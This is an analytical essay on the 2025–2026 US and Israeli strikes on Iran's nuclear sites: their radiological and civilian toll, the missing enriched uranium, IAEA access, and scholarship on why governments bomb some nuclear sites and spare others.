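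After the first Israeli attacks, Grossi reported radioactive and chemical contamination inside the Natanz site and normal radiation levels outside it. On June 22, the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (4)* (2025) reported no increase in radiation outside the three sites the United States had bombed. Two days later, *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025) concluded that the damaged plants had released some uranium and toxic chemicals indoors, with no impact on people or the environment in neighboring countries.

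Most of the local radiation readings came from Iran's own nuclear regulator, because IAEA inspectors could not visit the damaged plants. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025) also cites a monitoring network of 48 countries, which recorded normal levels around the Gulf. That network would have detected a major release from a power reactor, but it is poorly suited to detecting a small uranium leak near Natanz. Iran had some incentive to publicize any contamination as proof of the attackers' recklessness, but also some incentive to calm its own population. A health ministry spokesman said people kept calling to ask about radiation and were thinking of Hiroshima and Chernobyl.

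Burial may have helped contain the uranium at Fordow, but it was probably not essential. Israel destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz, which had also been enriching uranium to 60%, and radiation levels outside the site did not rise. The kind of material in the plants seems to have protected people nearby more than the rock did.

### Deaths at the plants and in people's homes

The American strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan killed nobody and injured 11 people, according to Pirhossein Kolivand, the head of the Iranian Red Crescent. He said four of the injured were still in the hospital later that day. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, uses his figures and thinks some of the injured may have been relief workers stationed nearby. Iran's health ministry found no radioactive contamination on any of the injured.

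Israel also attacked Iran's nuclear scientists, mostly in their homes in Tehran, in a campaign it called Operation Narnia. It said it had killed 11. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts almost 20, including those reported in the media, and says many of their relatives also died.

Mekhennet and colleagues, working with the investigative group Bellingcat, verified 71 civilian casualties in five of these strikes. The Jerusalem Post reported that all 71 were killed. That is plausible, because much of the evidence came from death notices, cemetery records and funerals, but "casualties" can include the wounded. A strike aimed at the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi killed 10 civilians, including a two-month-old baby, at a Tehran building known as the Professors Complex.

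| Attack | Reported toll | Source of count |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan | No deaths, 11 injured | Iranian Red Crescent, via Airwars |
| Five Israeli strikes aimed at scientists | 71 civilian casualties | Mekhennet and colleagues |
| All Israeli strikes in the war | 1,062 deaths, including 276 civilians | Iranian government, via Mekhennet and colleagues |

The civilian death toll for the whole war is disputed. According to IranWire (2025), Iran's health ministry had reported at least 430 civilian deaths by June 22, more than the government's later figure. *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran*, by the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC, says that more than half of the roughly 1,000 dead were civilians, and cites the bombing of apartment buildings and Tehran's Evin prison. None of these totals separates civilians who died near military commanders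 from those who died near other targets.

The difference between the plants and the homes is enormous, even allowing for these uncertainties. The United States dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz without killing anyone. The explosion at the Professors Complex was about as powerful as one 500-pound bomb.

Distance explains only part of this. By June 22 the war was nine days old, and Iranian officials said they had evacuated the three sites. The Red Crescent's count also leaves out Israel's surprise attack on Natanz and Isfahan on June 13, when more people may have been at work. The Isfahan complex stood at the edge of a large city, yet two dozen cruise missiles killed nobody there either. The missiles' accuracy and the evacuation probably mattered more than a few extra kilometers of empty land would have.

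Attacking at night reduced the danger to workers at industrial sites, as it probably did in Syria in 2007, but increased the danger to families asleep in apartment buildings.

The death of the scientist Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber shows that distance from a big city can offer little protection. On June 13, Israel struck his Tehran home while he was out, killing his 17-year-old son. He went to mourn at a relative's house in Astaneh-ye Ashrafiyeh, a small town about 320 kilometers away. An Israeli strike killed him and his relatives there on the last day of the war. Mekhennet and colleagues verified 15 civilian deaths, four of them minors, while Airwars reports at least 14 killed and 33 injured.

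An Israeli intelligence officer told the Post that limiting collateral damage was a major consideration in planning the campaign, but Israel still accepted the risk of striking occupied apartment buildings for targets it valued highly enough. Israeli officials believed that bombing the plants alone would do only temporary damage because the scientists could rebuild them. To Vima's *Inside 'Operation Narnia,' the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn't Pull Off* also reports that Israel targeted the scientists because it feared it had already lost the fight to stop enrichment. By making the centrifuges hard to destroy, Iran may have made its scientists, who lived among other people, more attractive targets.

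### The reactor that nobody bombed in 2025

Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power plant, stands on the Persian Gulf coast, roughly 750 kilometers south of Tehran. It is much farther from the capital than Natanz or Fordow, but bombing it could do far more harm. Grossi told the Security Council that a direct hit could release a very large amount of radioactivity. People up to several hundred kilometers away might have to evacuate, stay indoors or take iodine tablets, and authorities might have to restrict food.

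He gave the same warning about the two power lines that supply the plant. Reactor fuel still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, so the cooling pumps must keep running. If Bushehr lost its outside power and the backups failed, the core could melt. When Israel cut the power at Natanz, it endangered only the centrifuges.

The Bushehr plant is closer to Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar than to Tehran, according to Reuters' *Strike near Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant kills 1, says IAEA*. These countries get much of their drinking water from the sea, and all three host American forces. Governments in the region contacted Grossi directly about their concerns. On June 19, 2025, an Israeli military official said that Israel had hit Bushehr, but this was false and the military soon withdrew the statement. Neither Israel nor the United States targeted any of Iran's working reactors that month.

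Israel's choice of targets fits the idea that attackers avoid hot reactors. It bombed the unfueled reactor at Khondab but spared Bushehr on the coast and a small research reactor in the middle of Tehran. Grossi had warned that an attack on the Tehran reactor could have severe consequences for the city. But Israel might have spared Bushehr even without the risk of a radiation release, because Russia built the plant, supplies its fuel and had hundreds of staff there, and the plant contributed little to any weapons program.

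On March 17, during the 2026 war, a projectile destroyed a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. It hurt nobody and did not damage the reactor. The Moscow Times' *Russian nuclear chief condemns strike at Iran's Bushehr power plant* (2026) noted that neither Russia nor Iran said at first who was responsible.

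On April 4 another projectile landed close to the Bushehr plant, the fourth such incident in a few weeks, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026). A fragment killed a security staff member, and the blast affected a building on the site. Radiation levels did not rise. The IAEA used satellite images to confirm several impacts nearby, one just 75 meters from the perimeter, and found the plant itself undamaged, according to Reuters' *IAEA confirms impact of recent strikes near Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026).

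Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed "the aggressors" and called the strikes an intolerable escalation. It is unclear whether anyone meant to hit the plant, but even if the attackers were aiming at something else, they were willing to use weapons within a few hundred meters of a reactor that could contaminate several countries. The danger also grew without a direct hit, because a reactor needs trained staff to run safely. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, put 198 employees on buses to the Armenian border about 20 minutes after the April strike, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By May, Rosatom was continuing work on two more reactors at the site.

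## How did Iran respond, and was its program set back?

Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in June 2025, but it answered the American strikes with one attack on an air base, after giving warning. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating beforehand, and by late October 2026 the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair them. The agency had also lost track of enough highly enriched uranium for nine or ten bombs.

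### The attack on Al Udeid

During the 12-day war, Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel. Israel and its allies stopped most of them. The rest hit apartment blocks, a hospital in Beersheba and the Weizmann Institute, a research center south of Tel Aviv, and killed about 30 people.

Iran retaliated against the United States on June 23, the day after the B-2 raid. After warning Qatar and the United States, it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. American commanders had already moved most of their aircraft away, and Caine later said that about 44 soldiers had stayed to operate the Patriot air defenses. One missile got through and damaged a dome housing communications equipment, but nobody was hurt. Trump thanked Iran for the early notice and announced a ceasefire within hours.

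Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that Iran had used as many missiles as the United States had used bombs, and that the American base it attacked in Qatar was far from homes and city buildings. Iran, too, cited a target's isolation to explain an attack, which let it assure Qatar that it meant Qataris no harm. Qatar still condemned the attack as a violation of its sovereignty.

Iran's mild reply to the American strikes in 2025 was much like its response in January 2020, after an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, its most powerful general. Iran warned Iraq, then fired missiles at a base there that housed American troops, injuring more than 100 of them but killing none. Iran seems to prefer this kind of reply when it wants to respond to the United States without starting a larger war. The American strikes in 2025 had killed nobody, whereas Israel's had killed about 1,000 people.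 That may have made a mild reply easier to choose, but probably did not determine it.

### Few penalties for the attackers

Neither the UN Security Council nor the IAEA's board condemned the attackers in June 2025, unlike after the Osirak raid. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution calling for a ceasefire, but the United States could have vetoed it.

Grossi told the Council on June 22 that armed attacks on nuclear facilities "should never take place," repeating the position of the IAEA's member states. He devoted more of his statement to getting inspectors back to the sites. That September, Iran proposed that the agency's annual conference ban attacks on nuclear facilities, then withdrew the proposal under American pressure.

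Iran's own record also weakened its case. The IAEA's board declared Iran in "non-compliance" with its obligations on June 12, 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked the next day. Inspectors had found no violations at Osirak before Israel bombed it.

The strikes also hurt Iran diplomatically. Its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, partly because the agency had not condemned the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended.

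### Months, years or "obliterated"

On the night of the American strikes, before anyone had had time to assess the damage, Trump said they had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. Three days later, reporters obtained a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, which put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. By early July, CIA director John Ratcliffe, Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, Grossi and Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had also given their judgments.

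| Who | Judgment | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, June 21 | Enrichment sites "obliterated" | None given |
| DIA, leaked June 24 | A few months' delay | Early damage assessment, held with low confidence |
| Ratcliffe, June 25 | Key facilities would take years to rebuild | New intelligence from a source or method he called reliable |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, June 25 | Weapons capability set back by many years | American and Israeli strikes combined |
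| Grossi, late June | Some centrifuges could be enriching again within months | Iran's surviving knowledge and industry |
| Parnell, July 2 | One to two years, probably closer to two | Intelligence assessments within the Pentagon |

The officials had reasons to favor particular answers. Trump had ordered the strikes, Ratcliffe and Parnell worked for him, and Israel wanted to show that its war had succeeded. The DIA had less incentive to exaggerate, but it relied on evidence collected within about a day and knew it could see little underground. Grossi had told the Council on June 22 that nobody, including his agency, could assess the damage inside Fordow.

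Much of the disagreement also arose because people were measuring different things. Rebuilding an industrial plant with thousands of centrifuges could take years, while installing a few hundred machines in a tunnel might take months, so Ratcliffe and Grossi could both have been right. The Israeli commission added to its estimate that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not regain access to nuclear material.

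Later events do not settle the argument. In October 2025, four months after the strikes, Grossi said Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025). Iran may have been unable to restart, or it may have decided not to try while under American and Israeli satellite surveillance. A second war began in February 2026, before even the one-year estimate could be tested.

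### What survived the bombing

Before the strikes, Iran had around 20,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* reported in June 2026 that these sites now had none, or almost none, left to inspect. The attacks also damaged buildings at Isfahan that Iran used to convert uranium from one chemical form to another. Making a bomb requires conversion because uranium leaves the centrifuges as a gas and must be turned into metal for the weapon's core.

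Killing scientists deprived Iran of some experience, but the country had been enriching uranium for nearly two decades and had trained many other people to do it. Grossi said after the strikes that nobody could undo this knowledge. Syria had no such workforce when it lost its reactor, and Iraq had not yet learned to enrich uranium in 1981.

The uranium itself probably survived too. Much of the highly enriched material is thought to have come through the bombing, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*. The IAEA calculated that when Israel attacked, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Taking the full 60%, this gives:

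440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg per bomb ≈ 10.6

Some uranium-235 would be lost on the way to weapons-grade, because centrifuges split their feed into a richer stream and a poorer one. If the richer stream came out at 90% and the poorer one at 20%, Iran would get:

440.9 kg × (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 252 kg of 90% uranium

That contains about 227 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for nine bombs. If Iran reduced the poorer stream to 5%, it would have enough for ten. This range fits the "nine or 10 nuclear weapons" in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) and Grossi's figure of up to ten.

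Iran had already done about 99% of the work needed to enrich this stock to 90%. Making the stock from natural uranium takes roughly 55,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and raising it to 90% would take fewer than 600 more. A few hundred of Iran's advanced centrifuges could do that in months, so the attackers could have destroyed 98% of its machines and still left enough to finish.

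To make a bomb, Iran would also have to turn the gas into metal, shape it, and build the explosives and other parts, probably with fewer experts than before and with foreign intelligence agencies watching for any sign of the work. Grossi has stressed that having this material does not mean Iran has a weapon.

### Where is the uranium?

Ynet cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms of uranium may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. No independent source has confirmed the Fordow figure. If the Isfahan estimate is right, the uranium there alone would be enough for about six bombs.

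Iran stores most of the material in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. A truck could carry many of them, so the practical obstacle is getting into the tunnels. Trump has called the material "very, very hard to get," and The Jerusalem Post's analysis estimated that recovering it would take weeks or months and require special machines and protective suits. But American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the stock at Isfahan through a narrow opening. The site is under constant surveillance, which gives Iran a reason to leave the material there.

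None of these agencies can count the cylinders from a satellite. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but its inspectors have not been able to do so since June 2025. The agency told its members in June 2026 that it could not give the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts," according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The often-quoted 440.9 kilograms is therefore an estimate of what Iran had when the bombing began.

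Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It declared one at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers later hit, but the agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

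### Partial access, then almost none

Iran let some inspectors back in at first, under a law that gave its Supreme National Security Council control over access, according to Iran International. By November 2025 inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, IAEA (2025) reported. The bombed sites stayed closed. That month the agency's board demanded that Iran explain "without delay" what had happened to those sites and to the uranium, according to Israel National News.

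Inspectors' access then shrank further. The IAEA's reports in June and November 2026 each listed only one recently inspected site, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so inspectors can learn almost nothing there about the missing stock.

One reason Iran gives for keeping inspectors away from the bombed plants is safety. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible." Four Western governments replied in November that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi had repeatedly said there was no technical obstacle, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Grossi's view is more credible here because his own staff would be taking the risk.

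The second explanation is that inspections could help Iran's enemies. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran objects to Trump's threats of further attacks and to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. Iran also insists that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. This argument is convenient for a government that may be hiding something, but it isn't absurd, because an inspector's report on which tunnels still hold uranium would be very useful to anyone choosing targets.

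### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, about eight months after the ceasefire. The opening strikes targeted Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defenses, missile and drone sites, and airfields, and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and other senior officials. The attackers also hit nuclear facilities during the war, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes.

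Iran retaliated much more broadly this time. It took control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a large share of the world's oil and gas, and attacked targets in neighboring countries, including data centers. In early June, Iranian drones badly damaged a passenger terminal at Kuwait's main airport, killing one person and wounding dozens. A year earlier, Iran had emphasized that its target, Al Udeid, was far from anyone's home. The most likely reasons for the change are the killing of Khamenei and the war's much wider aims.

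A shaky ceasefire took effect in early April. On June 3 Trump said Iran had agreed to let American personnel help dig out the buried uranium once the war ended, according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S., Iran to jointly dig out Iran's buried nuclear material* (2026). Later that month the two governments reached an interim deal. American officials read out draft terms that called for Iran to "at minimum" dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

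Diluting the 60% stock with natural or depleted uranium would have forced Iran to repeat most of the enrichment work before it could make a bomb, which the bombing had not done. Inspectors could also have measured the material as Iran diluted it. But fighting resumed on July 7, mainly over the Strait of Hormuz. Three days later, Trump declared the ceasefire over but promised to keep talking, Abdalla (2026) reported in *Trump says US will keep talking to Iran but ceasefire is over*.

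### Pickaxe Mountain

Attention turned that summer to the tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain, which the attackers had not struck in June 2025. Ben-Yishai (2026) reported in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that Western intelligence agencies had tracked centrifuges moving into the site since the fall of 2025. Israel believed that Iran was also storing some of its enriched uranium there, according to Yeung's *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (2026).

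Trump was less certain. Asked in July whether Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain, he said, "They may have, we don't have it on record." He added that machines meant nothing without uranium, and in the same exchange promised to hit the area "probably pretty soon" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*).

Ben-Yishai writes that the attackers would first need proof of nuclear activity inside, new stocks of American bunker-busting bombs, and planning accurate to within meters. Even with these, Pickaxe Mountain could be too deep for the bombs, Vujanovic reports in *What is Pickaxe Mountain?* (2026). In November, Press TV's *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) called it beyond the reach of available weapons. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has a strong incentive to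 exaggerate, but the Pentagon seems to have had doubts too. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon agency had rushed to test munitions that might penetrate deeper than the GBU-57 bunker buster.

Fordow had started a similar contest between Iranian tunnel builders and American bomb designers. The 2025 strikes showed Iran roughly how deep the GBU-57 could reach and gave it a strong reason to build any new facilities deeper.

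### Referral to the Security Council

On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) emphasizes Iran's refusal to let the agency check the bombed sites and their uranium. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) points to an older investigation into uranium traces at places Iran had never declared.

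Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that any supposed non-compliance was a result of the American and Israeli attacks. That is a reasonable argument about access since June 2025, though Iran could have given the IAEA a written account of its uranium without letting inspectors into its tunnels. It does not answer the complaint that predates the attacks.

The referral has had little practical effect. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new measure. In the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* transcript, China maintains that the Council finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when an earlier resolution expired in October 2025. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the UN committee that should oversee the restored sanctions was paralyzed when the board voted.

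Russia and China also tried unsuccessfully to stop the Council from meeting on October 27. Grossi told the members that since June 2025 the IAEA had not identified "any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities. PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported this alongside Trump's claims that the 2025 strikes had obliterated the program and that keeping Iran from nuclear weapons was a major reason for the 2026 war.

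### Delay and intent

Grossi's finding is good evidence that the strikes stopped industrial enrichment at the known plants for at least 16 months, but much weaker evidence that Iran had given up. The Jerusalem Post's analysis argues that Iran may have abandoned the old sites because they were too badly damaged, and that building new ones makes more sense. Satellites would show repair crews at Natanz more easily than a small centrifuge hall in a tunnel. After 1981, Iraq left Osirak in ruins while it worked on a bomb elsewhere.

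It is also hard to say what the strikes prevented. American and Israeli intelligence did not believe that Iran had started building a bomb in June 2025. Iran has not produced one since, but that is little evidence that the strikes worked if its leaders had no plan to build one. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, because it lost its working centrifuges and conversion buildings, but how much longer it would need depends on what it has hidden.

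Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building a nuclear weapon may be growing. Iran stopped short of a bomb, and its enemies attacked it twice and killed its leader. But there is no public evidence that the new leadership has decided to build one. Iran remains in the NPT and told the IAEA in November that it was committed to resuming full safeguards when conditions allowed. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. These assurances are only weak evidence of Iran's intentions, since Saddam Hussein also stayed in the treaty while he hid Iraq's program.

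Iran's apparent willingness to dilute its uranium in June 2026 is stronger evidence, because a government determined to build a bomb soon would be unlikely to give up its best material. Supporters of the strikes could reasonably add that Iran made this concession under military pressure, after rejecting Trump's terms a year earlier. The deal collapsed before anyone could test whether Iran would honor it.

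The second war is hard to reconcile with the claim that the first strikes were decisive. Trump said in September 2026 that Iran had been "very close" to getting nuclear weapons. If that was true in February, the first strikes had delayed the program by about eight months. If the strikes had done what he claimed, Iran could not have been so close, and the war must have had other causes. The opening targets suggest that it did have other aims, including destroying Iran's missile forces and killing its leaders, so the war is not a reliable measure of how long the first strikes delayed the program.

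It does show that the attackers were not satisfied with the delay they had gained. Losing the inspectors made this worse, because nobody could verify that Iran had stopped, and every report of movement near a tunnel could be used to argue for another attack. In November 2026, Iran was refusing to discuss inspections until the threats ended, while Western governments were citing the missing inspections as grounds for more pressure.

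## Did isolation decide which nuclear sites were bombed?

Governments have bombed nuclear sites outside cities, including Al Kibar, Natanz and Fordow, as well as sites on the edges of large cities. They have also left other remote sites alone. When officials explained why they held back, they mostly cited retaliation, diplomatic consequences and the chance of failure, and said very little about the people living near the target.

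To learn whether isolation makes an attack more likely, one has to compare the share of remote nuclear sites that attackers bombed with the share of urban ones. The comparison also has to include sites that a rival wanted to destroy but did not attack. Looking only at bombed sites could be misleading, because most of them might be remote even if attackers had no preference for remote targets. For example, if 80 out of 100 nuclear sites are far from cities and attackers pick ten without considering location, on average eight of the ten will be remote.

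It is harder to tell whether isolation led to the strikes because owners choose where to build, often with an attack in mind. Syria hid its reactor in an empty canyon, and Iran said it built Fordow because enemies had threatened Natanz. If governments put their most alarming projects in remote places, rivals may bomb those projects because they are alarming, and isolation will wrongly look like the cause.

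In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. He also describes attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out, including ones on China, North Korea and Pakistan.

### China, North Korea and Pakistan

President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options before Kennedy's government included hitting China's nuclear sites with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's program together, but Khrushchev was not interested.

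China's sites ranged from urban to extremely remote. Its enrichment plant was on the outskirts of Lanzhou, an industrial city, while its test site at Lop Nur was in a desert more than 200 kilometers from any large city. The United States attacked neither. In April 1964 a State Department planner advised that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. He also warned that the United States might not have found every site, and thought that even a successful attack would delay China's program by only a few years.

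President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers reached a similar view that September. They would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, but agreed to look closely at bombing the sites if the two countries went to war for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

Fuhrmann attributes American restraint partly to the expected military costs. Rachel Whitlark, who studied the archives, puts more weight on each president's beliefs. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2018) on her findings, Kennedy was pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons and kept military options open, while Johnson was more optimistic and dropped them. Whitlark applies the same argument to decisions about North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria in *All Options on the Table*. The two explanations are compatible, since a president who thinks he can live with a nuclear-armed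 rival will accept less risk to stop one. But Kennedy didn't attack China either, so his beliefs better explain why he considered bombing it than why he decided against it.

In the spring of 1994, North Korea began unloading spent fuel from its Yongbyon reactor, which would have let it extract plutonium for several bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site with conventional weapons. Yongbyon is about 90 kilometers north of Pyongyang, much farther from the capital than Osirak was from Baghdad. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, later said the planners were confident they could destroy the reactor, even while it was running, without sending a large radioactive plume downwind.

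Building the Yongbyon reactor somewhere more remote would not have protected Seoul if a strike on it had led to war. Seoul is about 270 kilometers from the reactor but roughly 50 kilometers from the border with North Korea, within range of some North Korean artillery. In May 1994, military leaders told President Bill Clinton that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, in addition to civilian losses. Defense Secretary William Perry later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it," according to Fuhrmann. Even so, Perry favored sanctions backed by more American troops and kept the strike plan as a fallback. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang that June opened the way to a deal that froze the reactor.

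Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta is about 30 kilometers from Islamabad. Fuhrmann writes that Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi tried to arrange a joint raid on it with Israel in 1982 and 1984. She approved a plan but called it off at the last minute. Her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, considered a raid again in 1986–87. India held back partly because it feared that "the international community would condemn us."

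India also had to worry about its own nuclear sites. Pakistani officials considered attacking them in 1984, and the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had reportedly warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer a raid on Kahuta by bombing Trombay, a research center with a working reactor on the edge of Bombay (now Mumbai). Bombing Kahuta, an enrichment plant that could release little radiation, might therefore have exposed one of India's largest cities to a more dangerous attack. These details come largely from later accounts by officials and journalists, so they are less reliable than the American records on China. But the two countries did agree in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, wherever they were.

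Fear for civilians restrained the attackers in Korea and probably in South Asia, but those civilians lived in the attacker's own country or an ally's. The target's distance from its nearest neighbors did not affect the danger to those civilians.

### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for patterns in a data set covering 1941 to 2000. It includes every case they could identify in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that had no nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if at least one of the following had happened:

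- A leader or cabinet-level official authorized force, but no attack followed.
- A government asked another country to help it attack a third country's facilities.
- Leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for a strike in private, either within their own government or with foreign officials who were also considering one.

By this definition, a contingency plan that never left the armed forces would not count.

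"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" found that governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking another country's nuclear facilities when the two countries had already fought, when the country seeking a bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests conflicted. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and concern about international condemnation did not appear to affect their willingness to strike.

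In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate for past fighting, about 2.84, which is nearly three times its standard error. Rerunning the analysis did not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps had classified the historical cases correctly.

The finding on retaliation seems to conflict with the history of Yongbyon, but the analysis groups attacks that were only considered with attacks that were carried out, which may explain much of the difference. American officials seriously considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, so it falls in the same category as Osirak, which was bombed. If fear of retaliation prevented a strike on Yongbyon, the analysis would not show that effect. The finding is therefore better evidence about what makes governments seriously consider bombing than about what stops them.

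Neither the paper's abstract nor the pair's later summary of the work mentions a site's distance from a city or the number of civilians an attack might kill. The three factors they found important describe governments and the relations between them. These factors are the same for every nuclear site in Iran, so they cannot explain why an attacker would bomb Natanz and spare Bushehr. If the analysis left out location, its results neither support nor rule out an effect of isolation. A study of individual sites could test for one, but with so few attacks it would be hard to separate the effect of isolation from the effects of secrecy, burial and the value of the target.

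Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their results to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They wrote that a history of violent conflict is typically necessary for an attack, and noted that the only peacetime strikes since 1941 were Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, which had both fought wars against Israel. Because Israel and Iran had no such history, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than media coverage implied.

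Israel did attack, 13 years later, but by then the two countries had exchanged direct fire. The Washington Institute notes that in April 2024 an Israeli airstrike hit the radar of an air defense battery protecting Natanz and Isfahan. The case therefore fits the pattern the researchers had found, even though their forecast was wrong. The direction of influence is less clear, because the nuclear program was itself one of the main reasons for the hostility.

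The pair also studied whether attacks work, using 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They concluded that the peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less successful, often because the bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. The peacetime finding depends on only two raids, and scholars still dispute whether the one on Osirak delayed Iraq at all.

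Fuhrmann and Kreps credit the success of those two raids partly to Iraq and Syria each having concentrated their facilities in one place. They expected bombing to achieve less in Iran, which had several sites, possibly some secret ones, and enough experts to rebuild without much foreign help. By their reasoning, it mattered that Osirak was Iraq's only large reactor, and its distance from Baghdad was irrelevant.

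They also noticed that attacks delayed programs when the attacker struck long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law offers the least justification. In her 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer observed that governments had attacked countries suspected of developing a nuclear option, but not countries on the threshold of a weapon. The 2025 attacks on Iran were an exception to that pattern.

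Political scientists writing for the Rising Powers Initiative studied military conflict more generally and found that a country's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a bomb, then drops sharply once it has one. Iran's experience fits this finding better. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025, and that its leaders came to think that brandishing the program could invite an attack.

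### Bombed and spared sites compared

The distances below are approximate, and the judgments about retaliation refer to what the owner could have done at the time.

| Site and period | Distance from a city | Radiological state | Protection | Owner's power to retaliate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | 17 km from Baghdad | Reactor not yet fueled | Above ground, with air defenses | Limited by the war with Iran | Israel destroyed it |
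| Al Kibar, 2007 | 50 km from Deir ez-Zor | Reactor not yet fueled | Above ground, no visible defenses | Weak air force, but missiles with chemical warheads | Israel destroyed it |
| Natanz, 2025 | 40 km from Kashan | Uranium, no reactor | Main halls 8–20 m underground | Hundreds of missiles, but weakened allies | Israel and the United States bombed it |
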